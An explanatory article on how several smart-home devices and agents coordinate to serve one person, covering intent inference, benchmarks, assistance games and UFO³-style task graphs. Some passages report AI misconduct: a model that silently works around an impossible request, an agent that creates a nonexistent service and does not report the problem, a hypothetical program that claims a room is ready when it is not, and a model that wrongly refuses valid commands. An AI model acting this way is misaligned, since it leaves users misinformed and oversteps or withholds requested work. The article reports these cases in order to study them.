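# How many autonomous devices coordinate to serve one person, and how they fail

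## What it means for many devices to serve one person

Multi-device coordination is the problem of getting several machines, each with its own sensors and controls, to carry out one person's wish. Household assistants already handle easy cases. According to Amazon's *Alexa+ expands to Samsung TVs, BMW cars, and more in 2026*, Alexa+ works with tens of thousands of devices and services, and it adjusts the thermostat when a person says the room feels too cold. That request involves one device. Harder requests involve several at once, which then affect one another through the air, noise and electricity they share.

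Suppose a person says at seven in the morning, "I have a call at nine and the flat is stuffy, get it ready." Six devices could play a part. The phone's calendar has the exact time of the call. A motor on the window can let in fresh air, and an electric heater can warm the room afterwards. A robot vacuum can clean the floor, but it is noisy. The washing machine still has last night's load to wash and draws a lot of power. The speaker can talk to the person. The person didn't mention temperature, noise or laundry, but by nine they expect fresh air, a room warm enough to sit in, and quiet.

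The *principal* is the person whose wishes the devices should serve. (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses the word more widely, for any individual, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts.) The *intent* is the result the principal wants, including what they left unsaid. In this scene, it is a fresh, warm, quiet room at nine, rather than an open window. An *endpoint* is a device that carries out commands but makes no plans, such as a window motor that only opens and closes on request. A *device agent* is software that observes, decides and acts on behalf of one device or a small group of devices. An *orchestrator* is a central agent that interprets the request, divides it into *sub-goals* and assigns them. Each sub-goal is the part of the intent that one device agent has to achieve, such as "20 degrees in the study by ten to nine".

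Whether a machine is an endpoint or has its own agent is a design decision. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home prototype with the rule "Devices are not agents", under which lamps, speakers and cameras are endpoints. The phone is given an agent because some appliances can be controlled only through their maker's phone app, and because the phone has sensors that software on another machine cannot reach. *UFO³* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that spreads one request over several computers, uses "endpoint" differently, to mean whole desktops and servers that run agents.

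### One human, many systems

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies delegation to AI by the number of people and the number of systems, in that order. One person using one chatbot is single/single delegation, a family sharing one assistant is multi/single, and two flatmates with an assistant each are multi/multi. The stuffy flat is single/multi, because many systems serve one person. Critch and Krueger were writing about human extinction, but their classification also applies when less is at stake. They also note that machines serving one person can fail to coordinate and, for instance, use far too much energy.

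Their "single human" may be an institution if it is unified enough for an AI system to model it as one person. They say it is an open question when that condition holds, and the question also comes up in small households. A couple who both want the room ready for the nine o'clock call can count as one principal, but not if one of them is asleep next to the vacuum's charging dock. The single/multi case sets aside whose wish should prevail.

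The other half of the label also needs a definition, since a phone and a speaker running the same assistant could count as one system or two. Critch and Krueger use the criterion of *operational separation*, under which a unit has fast, rich connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators, but only limited connections to other units. They warn against the temptation to treat the whole collection as a single agent, because this hides the work of dividing responsibilities and balancing each unit's autonomy against the functioning of the group.

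Hammond and colleagues give three reasons for using several agents instead of one: physical constraints (parts of the job must happen separately and at the same time), efficiency (one agent in charge of everything may face an intractable problem) and robustness (others can still succeed when one fails). All three apply to a flat where one person gives the orders, though robustness is limited because if the device that opens the window fails, no other device can do it.

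### The problem in one formula

Number the devices 1 to n. Device i receives an observation oᵢ and, on that basis alone, selects an action aᵢ. The principal's satisfaction with the result is

U(a₁, …, aₙ; θ)

where θ stands for the wish. No sensor reads θ. The spoken sentence is evidence about it and so is the calendar entry, but neither settles whether 19 degrees is warm enough. (A fuller version would add the condition of the flat, which also affects the result. For this formal setting Critch and Krueger point to decentralised decision models, including variants with an uncertain reward.)

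The formula is hard because U depends on all the actions together. If it were a plain sum, f₁(a₁; θ) + … + fₙ(aₙ; θ), each device could maximise its own term and ignore the rest. In the flat it is not a sum, because an hour of heating is worth a good deal with the window shut and almost nothing with it open. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that span phones, computers and simulated home appliances, also scores the devices together, counting a run as a success only if every required condition holds at the end, on every device. About 28.7% of the failed runs had met at least one condition. The designers chose this strict rule, and a real person might be glad of a half-ready room, but a warm room is still a poor result if the vacuum roars through the call.

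The result can fall short because of θ, what the other devices observe and do, or the standard each device uses to choose its action.

**The person's wish may be unclear.** "Stuffy" might mean stale air or the smell of last night's cooking, and "ready" might include a clean floor if the call has video. Even a perfect controller with access to every sensor in the flat would have to guess, or ask the person through the smart speaker.

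**A device may lack information about what the others sense and do.** At 7:40, the call is moved to 8:30. The phone receives the change but the window opener doesn't, so it airs the room during the first half hour of the call.

**Pursuing a local score.** Device i may maximise some uᵢ that its maker found easy to measure, instead of U. If a heater is scored on how close the room is to the set temperature, it will heat harder when a window is open. Telling it about the window changes nothing, because its score still depends only on temperature. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that the tasks assigned to different agents may compete as specified, even if nobody intended it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a shared energy reserve where each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand, but enough withdrawals leave less for the whole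 group later.

A thought experiment separates these causes. If every device knew the person's complete wish, θ, the failures caused by ignorance of θ would disappear. If every device could also see everything the others observe and plan, the failures caused by lacking that information would disappear too. Any remaining failures would come from the scores.

It is easy to suppose that the middle cause is harmless so long as every device has the same objective. It is not, and two appliances are enough to show why. Let the heater and the washing machine each need one uninterrupted hour at 2 kilowatts before nine, on a circuit that trips at 3.5. The flat holds its heat well, so either hour will do for the heater. Both devices have the full wish, and both have U as their only objective. They can start at seven or at eight:

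U(7, 8) = U(8, 7) = 1, and U(7, 7) = U(8, 8) = 0.

Either order fully satisfies the wish, so the wish doesn't determine which appliance should go first. If each picks an hour at random, they choose the same hour half the time. If both follow the rule "take the earliest free hour", they choose the same hour every time, and the person gets a cold, dark flat even though both appliances' only goal was to satisfy them. Understanding the wish better would not prevent this, but a convention for which appliance goes first, a message between them, or a third party that assigns the hours would.

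Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how collaborating agents that cannot see one another's variables have no obvious way to keep their combined effect below a dangerous threshold. Hammond and colleagues call failures among agents with identical objectives *miscoordination*, and use *conflict* for failures to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. The distinction matters here because they think identical objectives are perhaps most likely to arise in practice when one principal deploys several agents.

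They also tested two language models, one trained on US driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, which they described as pulling over to the left. When the two had to clear a path for emergency vehicles, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. This rate can't be used to forecast failures in homes, because the experimenters deliberately created the conflict and used GPT-3.5, which is now old. However, each model had a sensible rule that was incompatible with the other's, and the same can happen with two appliances that have different factory defaults.

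Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They may be right, but *CooperBench* (2026), a test in which AI coding agents work together, found that communication alone did not improve coordination. The agents announced plans, then failed to keep to them or to anticipate what their partners were doing. Coding differs from housework, but the lesson applies to household devices too, since a washing machine that announces a seven o'clock start and begins at eight is worse than one that announces nothing.

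### Three arrangements

**One agent commanding many endpoints.** The simplest way to coordinate devices is to let one program select every action. Coordination then becomes planning within that program, and the individual devices have no objectives of their own. This does not reduce the uncertainty about what the person wants. By Critch and Krueger's bandwidth criterion, the arrangement is close to a single AI system, so it is a borderline example of the single/multi case. Products of this kind are already on sale. *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (Roepel, 2026) names those two assistants as the market leaders, and Digital Trends' *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* reports on a toolkit, still in preview, that lets appliance makers open their full range of functions to Alexa+. For example, a user can say that a football shirt needs a deep clean in cold water only, and the assistant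 picks the washing cycle. Researchers also test this arrangement. *SMH-Bench* (2026) has agents operate simulated homes, and *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) has a single agent schedule appliances around deadlines, calendars and a household power limit.

Central command has its own limits. An agent in charge of every device may still observe only a little at a time. *Unified Agent* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent that serves a user across several devices but sees through only one device's camera at any moment. On the paper's decision tasks, the agent scored 0.668 out of 1 with a compact record of earlier moments and 0.198 with only the current observation. Central control can also get harder as devices are added. *LLMind 2.0* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a central program that wrote separate control code for warehouse robots of different makes. As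 the number of robots rose from one to five, the program took longer and more often got some of the code wrong.

**An orchestrator over device agents.** Du and colleagues' remedy was to have the centre send sub-goals in ordinary language and leave the code to an agent on each device, which needs to handle only its own machine. El Makroum and colleagues built a household version, in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), with one orchestrator over three specialist agents for the washing machine, the dishwasher and the car charger. The HearthNet prototype responded to "I'm working from home today" by dimming the lights, turning down the speaker and switching off the television, the last through an app on the phone. It completed the routine in four of five runs, with a median delay of eight seconds, in one home-sized installation of four agents and about ten devices. The drawback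 of this arrangement is that the agents acting on a request don't receive the whole of it. A heater agent that receives "20 degrees by ten to nine" isn't told that the heat is for a call, or that someone else is about to open the window.

The DevicesWorld results do not settle whether adding an orchestrator over device agents is worthwhile. UFO³, which uses this design, completed 12.5% of the tasks running on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed 12% when it acted directly on all the devices, and the four models tested that way ranged from 9.5% to 12%. Li and colleagues describe the differences as relatively small.

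**Device agents that deal with each other directly.** Without a central coordinator, the heater's agent could ask the window opener's agent to report when the window closes, and start heating then. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes an established protocol for such requests, FIPA Request-When, which predates language models. Agents can also negotiate. In *LLM-X* (2026), one personal agent asks for proposals and others reply with offers. In the flat, the heater's agent might ask who can free the circuit at eight, and the washing machine's agent might offer to wait until after the call. This way, no machine has to understand every appliance. The weakness is that no machine has to hold the person's whole intent either, so two agents can agree on a plan that meets both their goals but leaves the room stuffy. The LLM-X agents were prototypes in controlled experiments, and they still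 negotiated through a shared exchange that handled registration and enforced rules.

Most deployed and tested systems have a centre of one sort or the other. *InconLens* (2026) counts centralised designs among the most widely used in practice. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) sorts 45 studies of language-model systems on networked devices into five families of architecture. In one family, with nine studies, planners delegate to workers. None of the five is defined by direct bargaining between devices, but the search required the vocabulary of language-model agents, so it would have missed older protocols between devices. Of the nine planner studies, four ran only in simulation or on stored data and a fifth had no experiment, so a common design is not necessarily well tested.

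## Working out what the person wants

Under any of these arrangements, some program has to turn "I have a call at nine and the flat is stuffy, get it ready" into a goal that devices can act on. It first establishes who spoke and which device they were using. It then works out what "it" refers to, which could be the flat, the study or the laptop that will run the call. Next it infers the aims the person didn't state, here quiet and warmth, and checks whether the devices can deliver all this by nine. After these steps, it acts, asks a question or reports that the request can't be met. A mistake in an early step carries through the later ones. For example, a program that takes "it" to mean the laptop may install the updates correctly but leave the study stuffy.

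### Which device the person means

The device a person has been using is often not the one that should respond. Someone who checks the calendar on the phone and complains about the air is engaged with the phone, but the window motor has to move. Liu and colleagues, whose agent sees through one device's camera at a time, therefore separate identifying the engaged device from choosing which should respond. Their agent has six tasks at each moment: detect the user and the devices, identify the engaged device, infer the intent, recall relevant information, pick the device or devices that should respond, and decide the next action. It may pick no device if none fits.

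Requests are difficult to interpret when the clue needed to understand them is no longer present. In one photographed scene, a person compares restaurants on a laptop and a tablet, working mainly on one of them. Once both screens are dark, they pick up their phone and ask it to text everyone the time for "the one I was just working on". Liu and colleagues' agent keeps a short record of how strongly the person engaged with each device, what they stated about each, and what they last asked for. It found the right restaurant's time in both versions of the scene. An agent with a full log of earlier observations identified the right device but recalled the wrong information.

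Two episodes prove little, so the main test used 200 rendered home scenes. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Decision | Short record | Full log | Current observation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged device | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.032 |
| Intent | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.354 |
| Recalled information | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.000 |
| Responding device | 0.734 | 0.757 | 0.605 |
| Next action | 0.777 | 0.472 | 0.000 |

Memory makes most of the decisions correct but does not improve the descriptions of intent, on which every system scored below 0.37. The short-record agent chose the right next action far more often than it described the intent correctly. Either it can act well without describing the purpose well, or the automatic judge that compared its descriptions with the reference was strict. The scenes also depend heavily on pointing. When the experimenters removed the pointing evidence, the score for the engaged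 device fell by 0.76, almost to zero. People at home may not point at their devices as consistently.

### The part left unsaid

Before language models, a home assistant needed either a direct command or a routine that someone had written in advance. In *Sasha*, King, Yu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to try vague commands instead. They gave language models a description of a home and 40 such commands, including "make it less stuffy", and had 20 people rate the resulting plans. Raters consistently liked 47% of the plans, consistently disliked 13%, and disagreed about the other 40%. In a home that had only smart lights, GPT-4 responded to "let the guest in" by turning on the entrance light. One rater thought this a reasonable use of what was available, while another wanted the system to admit that it couldn't open a door. Reasoning about the command's wording can't settle which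 response is better, because the two raters wanted different things.

King and colleagues then built a system, also called Sasha, that reasons in several stages instead of writing the whole plan at once. This reduced the number of plans involving irrelevant devices. In 2023, Rivkin and colleagues introduced SAGE, which had the model call one tool, read the result and then choose the next call. They tested it on 50 requests.

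Later tests are larger and check what happens to the home. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates homes in which temperature, light, humidity and air quality change gradually while devices run. The simulated devices follow Matter, the industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate. The 600 test episodes cover six kinds of request, each in a feasible and an infeasible version. For a complaint such as "It feels too sticky here in the living room", the agent succeeds if the humidity falls. GPT-5.1 succeeded on 80% of the feasible requests of this kind and GPT-4.1 on 44%.

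Misunderstanding explains little of GPT-4.1's low score on these requests. Seo and colleagues attributed 11% of its errors to a wrong inference about what the person wanted and 71% to operating the devices wrongly, for instance by adjusting an appliance before switching it on. Some failures were recorded because the model had set lights to fade over two or three seconds and the simulator checked the brightness before the fade finished. When the check was delayed by three seconds, the success rate rose from 44% to 62%. But the test is lenient in another respect, because it counts any change in the right direction as a success, while a person with a call at nine needs enough fresh air by then.

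Newer models do better still, particularly when they can inspect the home. *SMH-Bench* tested models on 150 ambiguous requests, first with a full description of the home and an immediate reply required, then with only a list of rooms and devices and the ability to look up the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.7% with the description and 92.0% with lookup, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3% and 91.3%. Checking the home can show what a request means without asking the person. If the bedroom window is already open, for example, "stuffy" probably refers to the study. Large homes remain harder, though. Gemini's 92.0% combines 98.7% in small homes, which average five or six devices, with 83.3% in a home with 135.

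These figures can't be compared directly with the ratings from Sasha, because the tests measure different things. Still, systems can now handle most of the vague commands that commercial assistants failed to handle in 2023.

### Timing, and requests that cannot be met

"Ready by nine" adds a schedule, and agents do worst on scheduled requests. In tests by Seo and colleagues, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 60% of feasible requests to do something at a set time, 72% of those tied to an event such as a dishwasher finishing, and 56% of those that required coordinating two or more appliances. Missing feedback is part of the reason. When an agent sends a wrong command directly, it gets an error message and can try again, as it did in over 40% of the successful runs with explicit commands. When a scheduled command is wrong, it fails later and the agent gets no error message.

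When Seo and colleagues told GPT-4.1 immediately that its scheduled commands had failed, it repaired 55% to 67% of them. When they only asked it to review its own schedule, it repaired at most 18.5% of the event-based commands and none of the coordinated ones. They treat the higher range as an upper limit because nothing in a real flat detects every failure immediately.

Some requests are impossible from the start, because the device doesn't exist, is already running at full power, or can't finish in time. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *HomeBench*, built the largest test of this kind, with over 170,000 instructions for 100 simulated homes of at least 47 devices each. An invalid instruction names a missing device or function, and the right response is to report an error. Each figure below is the percentage of instructions that a model handled entirely correctly, with and without four worked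 examples in its prompt:

| Instruction | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples | o3-mini, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device, valid | 46.7 | 74.3 | 83.8 |
| One device, invalid | 79.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Several devices, all valid | 13.9 | 45.7 | 57.5 |
| Several devices, all invalid | 0.0 | 61.9 | 64.0 |
| Several devices, mixed | 2.1 | 23.4 | 38.5 |

These models are now several generations old, and the levels would be higher today, but the pattern is more likely to persist. Mixed instructions contain about six operations on average. If a model gets each one right 86% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right with probability 0.86⁶, or about 40%. o3-mini scored about 86% on individual operations and close to 40% on whole mixed instructions. To succeed as often as a single command, a wish that involves six devices therefore needs far higher accuracy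 on each device.

The table also shows that GPT-4o did better on invalid single commands than on valid ones, which suggests that it reported errors too readily. When asked to set a bedroom light to 50%, it replied that the instruction was invalid, apparently because the light was off. Leaving information out of the prompt has a similar effect. Li and colleagues tried to shorten HomeBench's prompts by retrieving only the rooms that seemed relevant, but the search often picked the wrong rooms, and performance fell on valid instructions and rose on invalid ones. A model given no information about a heater in the study will refuse to operate it, whether or not the heater exists.

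Models are worse at refusing impossible requests when the requests are vague. In tests by Seo and colleagues, GPT-5.1 correctly recognised and explained 92% of impossible explicit commands, but only 50% of impossible requests whose aim it had to infer. No model exceeded 56% on these vaguer requests. GPT-4.1 often detected the obstacle and then worked around it. When asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump, it switched on the one in the living room without mentioning that the kitchen had none.

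### Sharing a goal without knowing it

In all these tests the person knows something that the machine has to work out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a formal model, which researchers also call an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human H and a robot R. The human's preferences are a fixed parameter θ, which plays the same role here as in the formula for U. Both players know in advance how likely each value of θ is, but only the human observes the actual one. At each step both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions. Both then receive the same reward,

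R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and the two actions. The players' joint aim is to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so neither needs a separate instruction to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. So in principle, a household program can replace its record of past remarks with a list of possible wishes and their probabilities, which it updates after each remark.

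Their office-supplies example shows why people should sometimes accept a slightly worse immediate result to show a robot what they want. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. In the first round, the human can make two items of any mix. In the second, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Let θ be 0.53, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.06. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, a robot that assumes the human just made the most valuable items infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average. It then makes 90 paperclips, worth 0.53 × 90 = 47.7. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.06, and the robot interprets this as a weak preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

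Telling the speaker that the call has video helps in the same way, because a moment's effort by the person prevents a worse guess by the machine. In the model, however, people know their own θ and it stays fixed, whereas someone may discover only at nine that 19 degrees is too cold. The model also has only one robot. Its optimal strategies require the person and the robot to agree beforehand on how to read each other's actions, and people rarely have such an agreement with devices like heaters.

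### When to ask

The simplest way to learn about θ is to ask, but questions take up the person's attention. Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.7 to one reading of "get it ready": fresh air and warmth in the study. Acting on that reading is worth +10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, so the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

If asking a question subtracts 2 from the result and the answer removes the doubt, the program acts correctly and the result is 10 − 2 = 8, so it should ask.

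With p as the probability of the likelier reading and c as the cost of a question, acting is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10 − c. Asking is better when

c < 20(1 − p).

At p = 0.7 a question is worth up to 6. At p = 0.95 it is worth only 1, and a program that still asks when interrupting the person does 2 units of harm is a nuisance. (If p is below 0.5, doing nothing is better than acting on the guess, and the limit stays at 10.) If a right guess gains G and a wrong one loses L, the limit is (1 − p)(G + L). It rises with the damage a mistake can do, which is a reason to confirm risky acts even when the program is fairly sure.

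Asking becomes less worthwhile when several devices do it separately. If the phone, the window opener, the heater, the vacuum and the washing machine each ask the person a question, the questions subtract 10 and leave a result of 0, compared with 4 for acting without asking. Even three questions would only match that 4. The devices therefore have to pool their questions through one program, which asks once and passes the answer to all of them. This also prevents the five devices from interpreting the same sentence differently.

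Pooling works this well because the five devices depend on the same unknown. With five independent unknowns and a 0.7 chance of guessing each correctly, the chance of guessing all five correctly would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the job counts only when everything is right, acting without asking would be worth about −6.6, which is worse than asking five separate questions. The program could still combine the questions by proposing a plan: "Window open until quarter past eight, then heating, and no vacuum. All right?" The person can accept it with one word or correct the part that is wrong.

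A question is worth less when the answer doesn't lead to better action. Seo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 ask about vague requests and also gave it corrective feedback after failures. Its success rate rose from 44% to at most 54%. In the payoffs used here, a gain of ten percentage points is worth 20 × 0.1 = 2, which equals the penalty for asking one question. The modest gain is consistent with their error analysis, since clarifying what a person means doesn't give the model the command that switches on the dehumidifier.

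Models also differ in whether they ask too often or too rarely. When models had to reply at once in *SMH-Bench*, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 60 cases where it should have acted, and acted in 25 where it should have asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite tendency, with 14 needless questions and 46 missing ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost even, at 33 and 32.

Under the benchmark's prompts, models should act if the context points to a single reading and ask if several are reasonable. That rule is easy to score but ignores the consequences of each choice. A second reading with a 5% chance of being right may well be reasonable, yet the program in the example above should ignore it. The benchmark's standard for judging questions is more useful. A good question is about a missing detail, such as the device, action, scope or time, and doesn't repeat what the person has already answered. "What do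 you want to do?" is too broad.

### How a single interpreter misreads a request

Asking the person helps only if the program detects that a request is ambiguous, and some misreadings occur without any sign of ambiguity. Mistakes about scope are among the easier ones to catch. For example, "Turn off the lights" may refer to one room, but a program may turn off every light in the flat. To prevent this, *SMH-Bench* prompts include a rule that a command covers every device of a type only if the person uses a term such as "all" or "whole home". A short question ("Just the study?") would also settle it.

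A program can also misidentify what the person is referring to when they correct themselves mid-sentence. In one of the benchmark's test commands, the speaker names the bedroom sensor and then says "no, wait, the living-room sensor". A program that acts on the first name changes the wrong device, and it registers no uncertainty because the sentence contained a clear name.

A missing constraint is harder to notice. King and colleagues found plans that set the lights to full brightness whatever the time of day. In the flat, a program might air the study until five to nine and leave it freezing for the call. The program estimates that p is close to 1, so the rule for asking never triggers. Better arithmetic can't help, because the estimate leaves out the missing constraint. The program needs to know that people don't want to take calls in a freezing room, or have a record of what this person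 complained about last time.

Over-reading is the opposite error, where the program treats a passing remark as an instruction. Someone who mentions a call may miss a delivery because the program muted the doorbell. Tests sometimes count a remark as an instruction when a resident wouldn't. For the remark "I am going to rest for a while", one answer key in *SMH-Bench* has a device playing light music. Many people would rather rest in silence, and a program trained to match that key would learn to disturb them.

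Finally, when a program can't carry out a request, it may do something that resembles it instead. Given "stop cleaning after sunset" in a home without a cleaning robot, GPT-4 planned to have the smart speaker stop the cleaning. King and colleagues found that raters gave their lowest marks to plans like this, which used an irrelevant device when the home had no suitable one. Similarly, if the study window jams, a program might run a fan in the closed room and announce that the room is ready. The person would then discover the stale air at nine, with no time left to open another window.

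## Splitting the request with a central planner

Suppose a program has interpreted "get it ready" as a request for fresh air, warmth and quiet in the study by nine. It still has to assign tasks to devices and put them in order. An orchestrator does both centrally and records the result as a *task graph*, a plan in which an arrow from one task to another means the first must finish before the second starts. UFO³, which Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft presented in November 2025, is a detailed working example.

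### A task graph for the stuffy flat

A reasonable graph for the flat has five tasks. The phone reads the time of the call. The robot vacuum then cleans the study while the open window airs it. When both have finished, the motor closes the window, and then the heater starts. Each arrow prevents a particular error:

| Arrow | What can happen if the planner omits it |
|---|---|
| Read the call time → vacuum | The vacuum is still running when the call begins |
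| Read the call time → air | The window stays open for a default period that leaves no time to heat |
| Vacuum → close the window | The window closes while the vacuum is still stirring up dust |
| Air → close the window | The window closes too early and the room stays stuffy |
| Close the window → heat | The heater runs with the window open and the room is cold at nine |

Suppose reading the calendar and closing the window take a minute each, vacuuming takes 40 minutes, airing an hour and heating 45 minutes. Done one after another, the tasks take 147 minutes, so starting at 7:00 means finishing at 9:27. Vacuuming and airing in parallel cuts the total to 107 minutes, the length of the longest chain of arrows (read, air, close, heat), and the room is ready at 8:47. Engineers call this chain the *critical path*. Extra devices can't finish the job sooner unless they shorten the critical path.

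Unnecessary arrows are also harmful. If the planner makes the vacuum wait until the airing is finished, the critical path grows to 147 minutes and the room isn't ready on time.

The washing machine and the heater can't run on the circuit at the same time, but either can go first. A task graph has no arrow for this constraint, so the planner has to choose an arbitrary order, for instance by drawing an arrow from the wash to the heating.

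Current models sometimes leave out links between tasks. *OrchBench* (2026) had models plan how several agents should carry out graphs of 10 to 100 tasks, and counted the information transfers missing from each plan. With 10 tasks, GPT-5.5's plans lacked 0.43 transfers on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's lacked none. With 20 tasks, the averages were 0.75 and 0.07, while the average for a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rose from 0.25 to 3.60. These results are encouraging for a flat, which needs only a small graph. However, the link from closing the window to heating carries no information, since the heater doesn't use anything the window motor produces. To include that link, the planner has to know that open windows let heat out.

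It can help to plan backwards, as the planner in *Raven* (2026) does, from the requested result to what that result requires. In the flat, a warm room requires heating, heating requires a closed window, and closing the window requires the airing to be over. Before accepting a graph, Raven also checks its identifiers and references, checks for cycles, and returns a specific error to the planner if a check fails. These checks can't detect the missing heating arrow, because the graph is well formed without it.

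### How UFO³ builds and runs a graph

UFO³ starts from a registry of devices. Each entry combines information from an administrator, the tools the device's agent advertises, and the device's own report of its hardware and condition. In the flat, the registry might show that the motor can open and close the window and that the vacuum's battery is at 30%.

The planner, a language model, receives the request, the registry and some worked examples. It divides the work into tasks and assigns them to devices in the same step, returning a machine-readable graph. Each task has a name, a plain-language description, tips for the device agent, an assigned device, a status and a list of the tasks it depends on.

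UFO³ distinguishes three types of arrow. An unconditional arrow makes the later task wait only until the earlier one ends. A success-only arrow lets it start only if the earlier one succeeded, and a conditional arrow makes it depend on some other test. If the window jams, an unconditional arrow lets the heater start with the window open, while a success-only arrow keeps the heater off.

A separate scheduler runs the graph. A task is ready when it is pending and every task with an arrow into it has completed. The scheduler sends out all ready tasks at once, so the vacuum and the window motor would start together as soon as the phone returned the time of the call.

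Each time a task completes or fails, the planner can add, remove or change the remaining tasks and arrows in the graph. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it made an average of 5.91 changes per request, of which 5.20 modified an existing task and 0.41 added a new one. Most changes passed results to later tasks, for instance by adding one machine's logs to the description of the task that wrote the report. In the flat, the planner would copy the time of the call into the heater's task.

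### Locks and checks

Editing a plan while devices are carrying it out risks one of them acting on an old version. Suppose the airing task ends and a sensor reports that the air is still stale. The planner starts adding 20 more minutes of airing, but before it finishes the edit, the scheduler detects that the original task is complete and closes the window.

UFO³ prevents this with a lock. When a task completes or fails, the scheduler stops sending out new tasks until the planner has finished editing, while running tasks continue. If more tasks finish during the edit, their reports wait in a queue, and the planner can respond to several together. The scheduler then checks the edited graph, adds any results that arrived during the edit, and releases the lock.

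Three rules apply to every edit:

- Each task has at most one active device, so two vacuums can't both take the study.
- The graph must have no cycles. If the planner made airing wait for heating while heating still waited for the window to close after airing, neither could start.
- Only pending tasks can change. Tasks that are running, complete or failed stay as they are.

The last rule is awkward in a home. If the call moves to 8:30 during the hour the window is open, the planner can't shorten the airing task because it is already running. A household version would need shorter tasks, such as airing for ten minutes and then checking the calendar again, or device agents with their own stopping conditions.

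Zhang and colleagues give a proof sketch that the rules still hold after every edit. They also ran a model checker, a program that explores every state a small system can reach, on three tasks and three devices. It found no deadlocks or broken rules in 7,168 distinct states. In that model, though, every graph automatically passed the test for cycles and every edit left the graph unchanged. The check therefore supports the rules for assigning tasks but does not test how the planner edits the graph.

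### The messages between planner and devices

UFO³ keeps a permanent connection open to each device agent, using a protocol called the Agent Interaction Protocol. Each device agent has two parts: a server that works out which commands a task requires, and a client on the device that executes them. The protocol has these messages:

| Message | Purpose | Harmless if repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| REGISTER | Announce a device and its capabilities | Yes |
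| TASK | Start or extend a task | To a limited extent |
| COMMAND | Make the device carry out one or more actions | No |
| COMMAND_RESULTS | Return the outcome of each action | Yes |
| TASK_END | Close the task with its result or error | Yes |
| HEARTBEAT | Confirm that the connection still works | Yes |
| DEVICE_INFO_REQUEST, DEVICE_INFO_RESPONSE | Update what the registry holds about a device | Yes |
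| ERROR | Report a fault | Not applicable |

The last column matters because networks sometimes lose replies. If the window motor opens the window but its reply is lost, the sender can't tell whether the command arrived. It can safely resend "open to ten centimetres", but resending "open ten centimetres further" could open the window too far. UFO³ therefore never lets the sender repeat a COMMAND without coordination.

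When a device loses its connection, UFO³ marks its unfinished tasks as failed, informs the planner and tries to reconnect at lengthening intervals.

### How UFO³ performed

Zhang and colleagues tested UFO³ on 55 requests across five machines: a Windows desktop, three Linux workstations and a Linux server with graphics processors. The requests were mostly office work and system administration, such as collecting error logs from the Linux machines, adding them to a spreadsheet and emailing the report. Both the planner and the device agents used GPT-5.

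The system completed 83.3% of the subtasks and 70.9% of the whole requests. Its success rate was only slightly lower for harder requests (66.7%) than for easy ones (72.2%). The people who wrote the requests judged the final results, and a language model judged the subtasks.

Dividing the average total working time by the average time per task gives about six subtasks per request. If each succeeded independently 83.3% of the time, all six would succeed in about 33% of requests. The actual rate was twice that, which suggests that failures clustered in a few requests or that the planner worked around some of them.

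The graphs were largely correct, and many of the failures happened when the device agents carried out their tasks. Some requests that involved moving files failed because agents could exchange only text. Some agents also went ahead when they should have stopped. One was told to start a service that didn't exist and created it instead of reporting the problem.

Zhang and colleagues report an average parallel width of 1.72. This is the total working time of all tasks divided by the length of the critical path, so for the flat's five tasks it would be 147/107, or 1.37. The largest number of tasks that could run simultaneously was higher, at 3.17 on average, so parallel width should not be mistaken for the number of devices working at once.

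They also report that UFO³ was 31% faster than sequential execution, though they did not run a sequential version. Requests took 243.7 seconds on average, and they compared this with the sum of all the planning and task times, 352.5 seconds. Planning while tasks run, which is also meant to save time, seems to have saved little. The average request took 65 seconds longer than its critical path, which is close to the 63 seconds spent on planning in total.

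To test how the system handles faults, the experimenters disconnected device agents during one request. It asked three Linux machines to run a long job and the Windows machine to list how long each took. They tried three versions:

- One Linux machine disconnected and later returned. The planner created a replacement task, which succeeded.
- The same machine disconnected and stayed offline. The retry failed, and the final report contained the other two results and a record of the failure.
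- All three Linux machines stayed offline. After the retries failed, the planner reported that the whole request had failed and invented no results.

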